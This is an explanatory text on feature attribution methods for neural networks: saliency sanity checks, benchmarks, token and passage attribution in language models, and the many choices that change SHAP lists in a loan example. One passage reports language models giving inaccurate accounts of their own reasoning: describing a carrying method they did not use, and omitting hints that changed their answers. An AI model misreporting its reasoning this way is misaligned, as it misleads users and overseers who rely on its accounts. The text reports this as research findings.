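An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, also produces a convincing outline of the object, although it uses no trained model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, working from the output back to the input, and computed new maps along the way. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised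 more than 95% of the labels, then compared the maps with those from normally trained networks.

| Method | How it works | Result when the weights were randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope of the output for each pixel | map changed |
| Grad-CAM | gradients for the last convolutional layer, which give a coarse map | map changed |
| Guided Backprop | gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | map stayed the same |
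| Guided Grad-CAM | product of the two previous methods | map stayed the same |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | gradient, or average gradient, multiplied by the pixel values | object still visible, but signs scrambled |

In the last row, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost at once when the comparison kept the signs. The object stayed visible largely because these methods multiply by the pixel values, so a white digit on a black background will show up whatever the gradients are. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst might mistake such maps for legitimate ones when the labels were shuffled, too.

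The argument began before this paper appeared, when the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) reported that random and trained networks produced similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly replied in *A Note about* (2018) and printed the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores below each map. This sum approximates the difference between the network's score for the image and its score for a black image, which is hidden when the colours are scaled. Adebayo and colleagues answered in the later paper that such properties would not affect how people perceive the maps. Both points seem fair, since Sundararajan and Taly were writing about the scores rather than how the maps look.

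Later papers questioned the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, the plain gradient and Guided Backprop both highlighted the right object and produced different maps for a random network, so the test did not favour either method. However, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found again that methods that leave the gradients unmodified are sensitive to randomisation, as is DeepLIFT.

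*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raised the more basic objection that a method returning random noise would pass with an excellent score, because it would produce a different map each time. The paper also showed that a good map should sometimes stay similar when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, whether they are trained or random. In a network with connections that skip layers, the scores for 1,000 classes after one layer was randomised were still clearly correlated with the original scores.

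When they instead covered parts of the image with a blurred copy and watched how the prediction changed, LRP and Guided Backprop did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Several of these researchers had helped develop LRP and so had an interest in the result, but the argument about noise holds regardless. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review, describes sensitivity to randomised weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. The test can identify methods that produce the same picture for any network, but it shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass.

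### Later benchmarks

Most newer comparisons remove features and measure how the prediction changes. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods on hospital records, using three prediction tasks and three networks. A method did well if removing the features it ranked highly lowered the predicted probability a lot, while removing the others lowered it only a little. For example, if removing the highly ranked features lowered a probability from 0.80 to 0.30, and removing the others lowered it to 0.75, the score would be 0.50 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.475.

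Integrated Gradients and SHAP both beat a random ranking in all nine combinations of task and network. DeepLIFT and LIME each did worse than the random ranking in three of the nine. DeepLIFT did worse only on networks with attention, which lets a network weight some parts of the input more than others. For those networks, a method that combines attention weights with gradients beat Integrated Gradients in four of six combinations and ran about 15 times faster. Explaining the predictions for all 137,778 patients in one task would have taken an estimated 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME.

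Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, instead generated data from known formulas, so each list could be compared with a "true" one. The table shows the average rank correlation, where 1 means the same order.

| Method | Linear formula | Nonlinear formula with few features | Formula with interactions | Seconds per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
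| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 33 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 15 |

Katakam's own method had the highest correlation with the true lists in all three settings, between 0.52 and 0.71. But the true lists describe the formula that generated the data, and the trained networks were right on only 84% to 92% of new cases. If a network has learned to use an irrelevant feature, an accurate attribution would report that feature and so correlate less with the true list. For the two nonlinear settings, Katakam also computed the true list by multiplying gradients by inputs, which assumes one way of attributing a nonlinear function's output to its inputs, and the methods differ on how to do this. On two real datasets, including one on credit card default, all the methods performed about equally well when Katakam removed the features each ranked highest and retrained the network.

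The two benchmarks disagree about whether SHAP or Integrated Gradients is better. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, suggests one reason for such conflicts, which is that the results of removal tests depend on how large the removed pieces are, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the predicted class or the correct one. There is currently no good basis for calling one method the best for all neural networks.

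### Choosing what to explain in a text answer

A language model predicts each token of its answer from the prompt and the tokens already written. The answer therefore has no single number like the loan model's 0.80, and an analyst has to choose which number to attribute to the inputs. Suppose a lender pastes an application into a prompt and asks for a decision, and the model writes "Refuse the loan".

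The analyst could explain the probability of a single token, such as "Refuse" as the first word. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for every token that a translation system wrote. Most of the credit for the German "und" went to "and", and most for "morgen" went to "morning".

The analyst can calculate the probability of the whole answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If they are 0.60, 0.95 and 0.99, the answer has a probability of 0.56. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, −0.51 − 0.05 − 0.01 = −0.57, so with Integrated Gradients the attributions for the answer are the sums of those for its tokens. However, these sums mix the decision with the wording. Once the model has written "Refuse", the words "the loan" are almost certain to follow, and in a long answer such words far outnumber the one that states the decision. The analyst must also decide whether the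 earlier words of the answer count as inputs. If they do, much of the attribution for "loan" may go to "Refuse the", and the applicant learns nothing about her file from that.

A third option is to explain a contrast, here "Refuse" rather than "Grant". The logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities equals the difference between their scores before softmax. Suppose the word "loan" in the prompt adds 3 to both scores, while "missed payment" adds 2 to the score of "Refuse" and subtracts 1 from that of "Grant". An explanation of "Refuse" alone would rank "loan" first, although it doesn't favour refusal. An explanation of the difference gives "loan" 0 and "missed payment" 3. This option fits Miller's finding that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. It seems the best of the three for a decision like this one.

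### Attribution to tokens and passages

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Integrated Gradients computes a share for each of these numbers and adds the shares to get one per token. The usual reference input is an embedding of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any actual word. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

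Attributing a model's predictions to individual tokens can reveal mistaken associations that a developer would want to correct. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they require. It reasonably associated "how many" with numeric answers, but it also associated the name "charles" with yes-or-no answers.

Recent comparisons on text provide limited evidence. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) tested three methods on a small model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Integrated Gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging", while a method based on attention weights often highlighted punctuation and special markers. SHAP's results varied from run to run. But the study mostly judged the highlighted words by eye, so results that matched human intuition did well whether or not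 they reflected how the model worked. The model also did not generate any text.

Another reason for caution is self-repair, an effect Fan and colleagues describe in which one part of a network compensates for a change in another. Attention weights must add up to 1, so if the weight on one word falls, the weights on other words rise. If these words carry the same information, the output hardly changes, and a gradient can make the first word look unimportant. GIM, a method developed for language models, corrects the gradients for this effect, but on the hospital records it did worse than a random ranking in two of nine combinations.

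The amount of computation depends on whether the analyst explains each token separately or the answer as a whole. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 steps per token for the translation system. At 100 steps, explaining each token of a 200-token answer takes 20,000 gradient computations. Explaining the answer's total log-probability takes 100, because one backward pass can compute the gradient of the whole sum.

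If the prompt contains documents, a reader may care more about which passage led to the answer than which words did. The basic method is to delete a passage and measure how much less probable the same answer becomes. For ten passages, this takes 11 runs, including one with nothing deleted, while trying every combination takes 1,024. As in the "1 OR 1" example, deleting one passage at a time gives no credit to two passages that contain the same fact.

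*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes random sets of sentences and fits a simple formula to the results, much like LIME, so it doesn't have to try every combination. It reports good results from as few as 32 runs. It also distinguishes passages that caused an answer from passages that support it. A model might answer correctly from memory even though a document in the prompt confirms the answer. Deleting that document would have no effect, so the method would give it no credit, although a reader could properly cite it as evidence.

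### Inputs, internal steps and the model's own account

All these methods connect inputs to outputs and leave out the steps in between. If a model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, these methods can give high scores to "capital" and "Dallas", but they can't show whether the model worked out that the state was Texas or had memorised the answer. The hospital benchmark suggests that the better methods are more reliable than chance at picking out inputs that affect the prediction, but this is compatible with many different internal calculations.

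Internal tracing tries to identify those steps. Researchers break a network's activity into components that seem to represent recognisable concepts, trace how these affect one another, and test the result by changing a component directly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found such a component for Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced it with the one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step. But they reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Applying attribution methods to the components does not reliably replace these direct tests. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attribution scores for 116 internal components with the effects of changing them directly. The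 scores from SHAP and Integrated Gradients had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects, and they did not reliably predict whether an effect was positive or negative.

A user can also ask the model for its reasons. The reply is easy to read but, like a stated confidence, it may not match the computation that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of components estimated the rough size of the sum and another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the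 time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a lender shouldn't accept such an account without checking it. If a model writes that it refused a loan because of a missed payment, the lender can delete the missed payment from the prompt and see whether the model still refuses.

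## Why can one prediction receive several different attribution lists?

SHAP gave the refused applicant's debt a share of 0.30, LIME at its default width gave it 0.34, and the gradient gave it 0.50, although neither the model nor her file changed. The lists differ because of choices the analyst makes, such as which applicant to compare her with, which number to explain, and how to run the model when treating a feature as unknown. Random sampling can't be the cause, because the loan example is small enough to compute every share exactly. Retraining the model can also change the list.

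### Compared with whom?

If the reference input is an applicant with neither problem, SHAP assigns 0.30 to the refused applicant's debt and 0.40 to her missed payment. If the bank instead compares her with an applicant who also has high debt but no missed payment, the prediction is 0.20 for that applicant and 0.80 for her. The two differ only in the missed payment, so it gets the full 0.60 and debt gets 0.

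The bank can also compare her with many people and average the lists. Suppose again that 60 of 100 applicants have neither problem, 20 have only high debt, 10 have only a missed payment and 10 have both.

| Compared with | Reference prediction | Debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| an applicant with neither problem | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| an applicant with only high debt | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
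| an applicant with only a missed payment | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| the 90 applicants who got loans | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| all 100 applicants | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

In every row, the reference prediction and the two shares add up to 0.80, so completeness doesn't determine which row to use. That depends on what the reader wants to know. Miller's point about contrasts applies here, since choosing a reference input amounts to choosing the foil. If an applicant wants to know why other people got loans and she didn't, the comparison with the 90 successful applicants is probably the most useful. The comparison with all 100 includes ten people with the same record as hers, who add nothing to either share and so make both smaller.

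A feature with a share of zero can still affect the prediction. In the second row, debt gets 0 only because both applicants have it. Paying off the debt would still lower her prediction from 0.80 to 0.30. A bank that wanted to keep debt out of its letter could choose this reference and still print only correct numbers.

If a feature has more than two possible values, changing the reference can also change the sign of its share. In the linear model where each 1,000 of debt adds 0.01, debt has a share of +0.18 for an applicant who owes 30,000 when the reference is the average, but −0.10 when the reference is somebody who owes 40,000.

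*Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which changing the reference from zero to the mean could reverse the sign Integrated Gradients gave to most features of the same input. According to the survey, this is a failure of the method only if the analyst hides the reference or presents the result as the only correct one. That seems right for loans, where people can name the comparison they care about. It is harder to apply to images, because hardly anyone wants to compare a photo of a butterfly with a black square. The survey considers an all-zero reference almost always wrong for images and prefers a blurred or average image.

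### Probability, log-odds or the decision

An analyst also has to choose which number to explain. Suppose a model adds up log-odds, the reference input has log-odds of 3, and features A, B and C add +3, −2.5 and +5. The explained case has log-odds of 8.5. On this scale, each feature's Shapley value is the amount it adds. If the analyst explains the probability instead, the Shapley values are quite different.

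| Feature | Share in log-odds | Share in probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3.0 | +0.074 |
| B | −2.5 | −0.115 |
| C | +5.0 | +0.088 |

By size, the order is C, A, B in log-odds and B, C, A in probability, so B moves from last place to first.

This happens because the curve from log-odds to probability flattens near 1. The reference input already has a probability of 0.953, so adding a single feature to it can't raise the probability by as much as 0.05. Adding A alone raises it to 0.998, and adding C alone raises it to 0.9997. Adding B alone moves the case to the steep part of the curve and lowers the probability to 0.622, a drop of 0.33. A and C still get shares above 0.05 because they are sometimes added after B, when the probability has more room to rise. For example, adding A after B raises the probability from 0.622 to 0.971.

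On the log-odds scale, an additive model's shares don't depend on the order in which features enter. Differences between very high probabilities are also easier to see, since going from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the odds by about ten but adds only 0.009 to the probability. But the lender's expected value from a loan, 35 − 100p, depends directly on the probability, so the probability scale is the natural one for measuring how much each feature contributed to the expected loss.

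The applicant might ask only about the refusal. The analyst can then explain an output that is 1 for a refusal and 0 for a loan. In the loan table, neither problem alone leads to a refusal, but both together do, so debt and the missed payment get 0.50 each, and the missed payment no longer ranks first. Log-odds would give 1.52 to debt and 2.06 to the missed payment, which is almost the same ratio as 0.30 to 0.40 on the probability scale. A change of scale can therefore matter a lot or hardly at all, and a reader can't tell which from a list on one scale.

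### Features that carry the same information

Shapley's rule requires the model's output when only some features are known, but an ordinary model can't run with blanks in its input. With a single reference input, a program fills each blank with that input's value for the feature. With a set of reference cases, it has two main options. It can fill the blanks with values from all the cases, regardless of the known features' values, which researchers call the interventional or marginal approach. Or it can condition on the known features and use only values that occur with them.

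Suppose a model returns 0.80 for applicants with high debt and 0.20 for everyone else, and half of all applicants have high debt, so the average prediction is 0.50. The bank's file contains the debt twice, as x1 and as an exact copy, x2. The model uses only x1. For an applicant with high debt, the calculation looks like this:

| | Independent replacement | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| output when nothing is known | 0.50 | 0.50 |
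| output when only x1 is known | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| output when only x2 is known | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| output when both are known | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| share of x1 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| share of x2 | 0 | 0.15 |

Conditioning gives x2 half the credit because anyone who knows x2 also knows x1, while independent replacement gives x2 no credit because the model never uses it.

Both results satisfy Shapley's four axioms, so we can't use the axioms to choose between them. Even under the dummy axiom, x2 can receive a share when we use conditioning, because knowing x2 changes the value function from 0.50 to 0.80.

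Independent replacement has the advantage of describing the model. An engineer who deletes x2 from the file will find that no prediction changes, as its share of zero suggests. But the method runs the model on cases that can't exist, such as an applicant whose debt is high in one column and low in its copy. This does no harm here, since the model ignores x2. With a model that uses both income and tax, however, the method might create an applicant who earned 15,000 and paid 40,000 in income tax. The training data included no such person, so the model's default prediction may be arbitrary, yet it still affects the shares.

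Conditioning avoids impossible cases and measures how informative a feature is about the output, but it can give credit to features the model doesn't use. Suppose a model uses postcode but doesn't take ethnicity as an input, and an analyst adds ethnicity to the list of features. Conditioning would give ethnicity some of the credit wherever it is correlated with postcode. An auditor looking for indirect discrimination might want this, but an applicant who saw the list would reasonably conclude that the model had used her ethnicity.

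Conditioning is also hard to carry out. The bank needs past applicants who match her on the known features, and with thirty features there may be none. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes substituting either a statistical formula, such as a multivariate normal distribution, or a second model trained to fill in realistic values. Errors in either would affect the shares.

For tabular data, the survey recommends reporting interventional TreeSHAP by default and discussing the conditional version when the correlation has a real meaning, such as when one column is calculated from another. It also paraphrases a theorem by Janzing and colleagues, which says that the two approaches can differ by an arbitrarily large factor when features are perfectly correlated. But the difference can be small in practice. For the 100 applicants above, independent replacement gives debt 0.23 and the missed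 payment 0.36, while conditioning gives 0.22 and 0.37. Debt and missed payments are only loosely related among these applicants, since 50% of those with a missed payment have high debt, compared with 30% of all applicants.

If x1 and x2 are exact copies, they can be treated as one feature called debt, which then gets 0.30 under either approach. This works because the ranking depends on what counts as a feature. Debt with a total share of 0.30 ranks above a missed payment with 0.20, but if the file splits debt into three columns with 0.10 each, the missed payment ranks first, even though the applicant's situation is the same.

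### Adding causes to the calculation

If high debt makes people miss payments, neither approach fully reflects that causal relationship. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* that independent replacement leaves out debt's indirect effect through missed payments. They object to conditioning because it also works from effect to cause. Learning that somebody missed a payment makes high debt more likely, so the missed payment gets credit for debt it didn't cause.

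Several variants of Shapley values use a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Causal Shapley values replace conditioning with intervention. They calculate what would happen if somebody set the known features to the applicant's values, which changes the effects of those features but not their causes. Asymmetric Shapley values keep only the orders in which causes enter before their effects.

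Suppose that debt causes missed payments among the 100 applicants and that the two have no common cause. Setting debt to high for everyone would raise the average prediction from 0.21 to 0.40, because more people would miss payments. Giving everyone a missed payment would raise it only to 0.45, compared with 0.55 under conditioning, because their debts would not change.

| Treatment of unknown features | Debt | Missed payment |
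|---|---|---|
| independent replacement | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| conditioning | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| causal, all orders | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| causes before effects | 0.19 | 0.40 |

Debt gets its smallest share when causes enter first, because it then always enters before the missed payment, and the missed payment receives everything that appears only when both are present. Sun and colleagues criticise asymmetric values because a cause never gets credit for what it does together with its effects. They also object to the causal version with all orders, because it sets an effect to the applicant's value without also setting the cause that may have produced it.

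Another method, Shapley Flow, attributes the prediction to whole paths through the graph. According to Sun and colleagues, it assumes that only features without recorded causes make contributions of their own. Under that assumption, a payment that the applicant missed through forgetfulness rather than debt would get no credit of its own. Their proposal, DAG-SHAP, gives each arrow a share, which separates debt's direct effect on the prediction from its effect on missed payments. They list four properties, which they call causality, efficiency, externality and exogeneity, and report that only DAG-SHAP has all of them.

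All these variants depend on the causal graph being right. If job loss causes both debt and missed payments, for example, the arrow from debt to missed payments may be wrong or too strong. Causal variants seem worth using where people know the mechanism well. Elsewhere, they replace one contestable assumption with another, though the new one is at least visible.

### How often do methods disagree in practice?

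*Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces most differences between methods to five choices, which analysts often leave unstated: the reference input, the value function, the path along which a method such as Integrated Gradients averages, the neighbourhood from which a method such as LIME draws its variations, and the rule by which LRP or DeepLIFT passes credit back through a network. Two methods usually differ in more than one of these, so some disagreement is to be expected.

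Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how much attribution methods disagree. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features came top, in what order and with which sign, but almost none minded whether the numbers matched, because LIME's coefficients and SHAP's shares are different kinds of quantity. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one list and against it in another.

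The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Four compare the top features of two lists. Suppose one method's top four are missed payment (+), debt (+), income (−) and age (+), and another's are missed payment (+), income (−), debt (−) and postcode (+). Three of the four features appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 0.75. Only missed payment has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 0.25. Missed payment and income have the same sign in both, so sign agreement is 0.50. Only missed payment has both the same position and the same sign, so signed rank agreement is 0.25. The other two measures compare how the lists order any set of features the user selects.

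They then applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods to models trained on criminal records, German credit records, news articles and photographs. They took enough samples for the lists to stabilize, so sampling noise should explain little of what they found.

On the criminal records, which have seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders when explaining a neural network. Disagreement was generally stronger on the credit records, which have 20 features. On the news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both worked with large patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001 across individual pixels.

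Results for the gradient methods suggest that much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure only slopes, and a feature with a steep slope can still get no credit from Integrated Gradients if its value equals the reference value.

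*Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore argues that two methods really conflict only if they still disagree after the analyst has matched them. The analyst should check that both explain the same output with the same features, then compare their references and value functions, and then measure each method's approximation error. The argument is sound, but it gives limited help to a data scientist whose matched methods produce two correct but different lists and who must show one of them to a customer.

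Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, to choose between conflicting lists for the same prediction. When participants saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the times it was offered and gradient times input 7.0% of the times it was offered. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third said that one list matched their intuition better. Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Half of them used personal rules of thumb, 36% had no way to resolve the conflict, and 14% suggested measuring how well each list matched the model.

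Choosing a list by intuition is worrying because it discards surprising ones. A developer of the model that used patients' ID numbers, for example, might have thrown away the list that revealed the fault because another looked more medically sensible.

Another response is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control the amount of disagreement between methods during training. This could make a model easier to explain, since methods agree when features don't interact, and training for agreement may reduce those interactions. But two methods can agree and both be misleading, so agreement is weaker evidence once developers have trained for it.

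### Retraining the model

When a bank retrains its model, the attribution list can also change, even if the predictions hardly do. Suppose the first version of the debt model uses only x1 and the second uses only its copy, x2. Every real applicant gets the same probability from both, but independent replacement attributes the whole 0.30 to x1 in the first version and to x2 in the second. This differs from predictive multiplicity, where the probabilities change.

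*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) presents a theorem that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if retraining can reverse the importance of two correlated features. A ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance. It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained version of the model, and complete if it ranks every pair of features without ties. This meaning of "complete" is unrelated to the one in which shares add up.

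To prove this, suppose one version of the model relies more on income and another relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, say income above the ratio. A stable ranking must then place income above the ratio for both versions, which is unfaithful to the version that relies more on the ratio.

Put this way, the theorem is unsurprising, and Caraker and colleagues call the proof deliberately simple. The result depends mostly on the assumption that importance reverses, so the important questions are why and how often this happens. Their main explanation concerns boosted trees, which a program grows one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. If two features carry nearly the same information, the first tree may use either one by chance. That tree then accounts for much of the information they share, leaving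 the other feature less to contribute.

In their idealised calculation, the lucky feature ends up with 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. That is 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9, but in their experiments the ratio at that correlation was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. The trees in a random forest don't depend on each other, so the advantage tends to average out. Two nearly equal features can still change places in the list, but their scores will be close.

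To find out how common reversals are, they trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

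The paper's introduction overstates the result when it says that the most important feature changes in 68% of the datasets. The survey counted a dataset if any pair of features was unstable, even one near the bottom of the ranking. A dataset with 100 features has thousands of pairs and therefore many more chances to be counted, which probably explains part of the difference between small and large datasets. The paper also suggests that the true figure is between 75% and 85%, but it gives the statistical power behind this estimate as 60% in one place and 32% in another.

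Two of its tests are more informative about loans. In a simulation with 10,000 applications, the models used five related kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and three unrelated features. For 43.2% of the refused applicants, the top reason for refusal depended on which of 25 models the researchers used. On real data from Lending Club, a loan company, they found no unstable pairs of features. Some features were strongly correlated, such as age and length of credit history, but one feature in each such pair was always clearly more important. Reversals therefore seem to require features that are both correlated and about equally important. A lender can check for reversals by retraining its model a few times.

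Conditioning would remove the problem for exact copies, since it gives x1 and x2 0.15 each in both versions of the debt model. Caraker and colleagues argue that it doesn't help when features are similar but not identical and have equal effects, because a tiny difference is enough to reverse their ranking. They ran their experiments with the SHAP program's interventional setting, and they acknowledge that this is not a definitive test of conditioning.

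### Averaging over models

One proposed remedy is to train many models, compute each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and average the results over the models. Features whose order varies by chance from model to model then have similar averages, and the analyst reports them as tied. In tests on artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, the rate at which correlated features changed order fell from 18.7% for single models to 3.7% for averages over 25 models.

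The number of models needed depends on how far apart two features really are. For a 5% chance of getting their order wrong, the formula is

M = 2.71 × (σ / Δ)²

where Δ is the true difference in importance and σ is how much the measured difference typically varies between retrained models. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For two measurements of tumour size in a breast cancer dataset, Δ was only about 0.15 of σ, so the formula gives about 120. If there is no true difference, no number of models will establish an order, and a tie is the correct answer.

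A researcher can use an average over 25 models to see which features tend to be useful for prediction. The average is less suitable for the refused applicant, because her refusal came from one particular model. If that model relied on her salary, a list that ranks salary and bonus equally is more stable but describes her case less accurately. Caraker and colleagues accept this distinction and recommend that anyone debugging a particular model look at its own SHAP values, with a warning about instability.

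A lender could avoid the conflict by also making its predictions with the average of the 25 models. By the additivity axiom, the average of their signed SHAP lists would then be the exact list for the prediction that led to the refusal, provided all the lists use the same reference, value function and probability scale. Averaging takes more computation, but makes both the probability and its explanation depend less on a random seed.

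*The Attribution Impossibility* is a preprint by independent researchers, and its broader claims warrant some caution. It mainly concerns rankings over a whole dataset, although the simulated refusals suggest that lists for single applicants have a similar problem. A computer has checked its proofs, but this can't show that the assumptions hold for real models. The preprint also misstates a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns what complete and linear attribution methods can reveal about a model. It presents the theorem as proof that no method can be both complete, in the usual sense, and linear, but Shapley values are both.

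### What to print next to the list

Because a list depends on so many choices, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes ten things a study should report with it. The table applies them to the loan example.

| Item to report | Answer for the list "debt +0.30, missed payment +0.40" |
|---|---|
| model and output explained | the four-row table; probability of default |
| features and how the list displays them | two yes/no features; signed shares |
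| reference input | an applicant with neither problem |
| value function or neighbourhood | unknown problems count as absent |
| path, orders or sampling | both orders |
| axioms satisfied | Shapley's four |
| approximation error and random seeds | none, because the calculation is exact |
| result of randomising the weights or labels | not applicable, since nobody trained this model |
| test of faithfulness or stability | correct for the applicant and the reference, 0.20 too high for applicants with one problem |
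| known weaknesses in this setting | hides the interaction between debt and missed payment |

The checklist is for researchers, and few applicants would want all ten answers. The output and the reference input probably matter most to them, and one sentence can state both: "Compared with an applicant who has neither problem, your debt added 0.30 to the predicted probability of default and your missed payment added 0.40."

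The checklist's entry on random seeds concerns the sampling of variations, and its stability tests concern small changes to the input, but it has no separate item for retraining. A lender with many overlapping features, such as six monthly card bills, should also report how often the top reasons change when it retrains the model.

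## What can be inferred about a model from an attribution list?

The refused applicant has the list "debt +0.30, missed payment +0.40" and wants to know whether clearing her debt would get her the loan. She can't learn this from the list, because two models can produce the same list for her and still give different results once she clears the debt. In the table, model A is the loan model used so far and model B is another invented one.

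| Applicant | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| neither problem | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| high debt only | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| missed payment only | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| both | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Model B is additive, with debt adding 0.30 and a missed payment 0.40, so it has the same SHAP list as model A. If the applicant clears her debt, model A gives her 0.30 and the lender approves the loan, but model B gives her 0.50 and the lender still refuses. Integrated Gradients also returns the same list for both models, so a second method won't necessarily reveal the difference.

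Many other tables fit this list. If we already know that an applicant with neither problem has 0.10 and one with both has 0.80, we can infer from the list only that a missed payment alone gets 0.10 more than high debt alone. A model that gave 0.85 for high debt alone and 0.95 for a missed payment alone would fit too. Under that model, clearing the debt would raise her prediction from 0.80 to 0.95, even though debt has a positive share.

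If she knows that the reference input is an applicant with neither problem, she can safely conclude that solving both problems would get her the loan under any of these models. By completeness, that applicant's prediction is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10.

The example shows the difficulty but doesn't prove that lists always fail. With only two yes/no features, different numbers could settle her question. If the missed payment's share exceeded the debt's by 0.40, an applicant with only a missed payment would get at least 0.40, so clearing the debt would not be enough.

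### No better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), treating the reading of a list as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that slightly more debt raises the applicant's prediction, and the alternative that slightly more debt lowers it. The reader sees only the list and uses some rule, possibly a randomized one, to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis.

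Specificity is the probability that the reader keeps the null hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the alternative is true. Bilodeau and colleagues use the rule's worst result over all the models that fit each hypothesis, since someone facing an opaque model doesn't know which of them she has. Always rejecting gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each. The sum is 1 for any rule that ignores the list. According to the theorem, no rule based on a complete and linear method can do better:

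specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

We can see why from models A and B. Suppose the applicant reads her list and concludes with probability q that clearing the debt would be enough. She is right with probability q if the lender uses model A and with probability 1 − q if it uses model B. Her list is the same in both cases, so q is also the same, and the two probabilities add up to 1 whatever rule she follows.

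Here, a method is linear if it gives each feature of an additive model the attribution that feature would get if its own term were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

The theorem makes two main assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take any value in an interval around the applicant's own, and the reference input, or at least some of the reference cases, must lie outside the range of changes she is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near her case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere.

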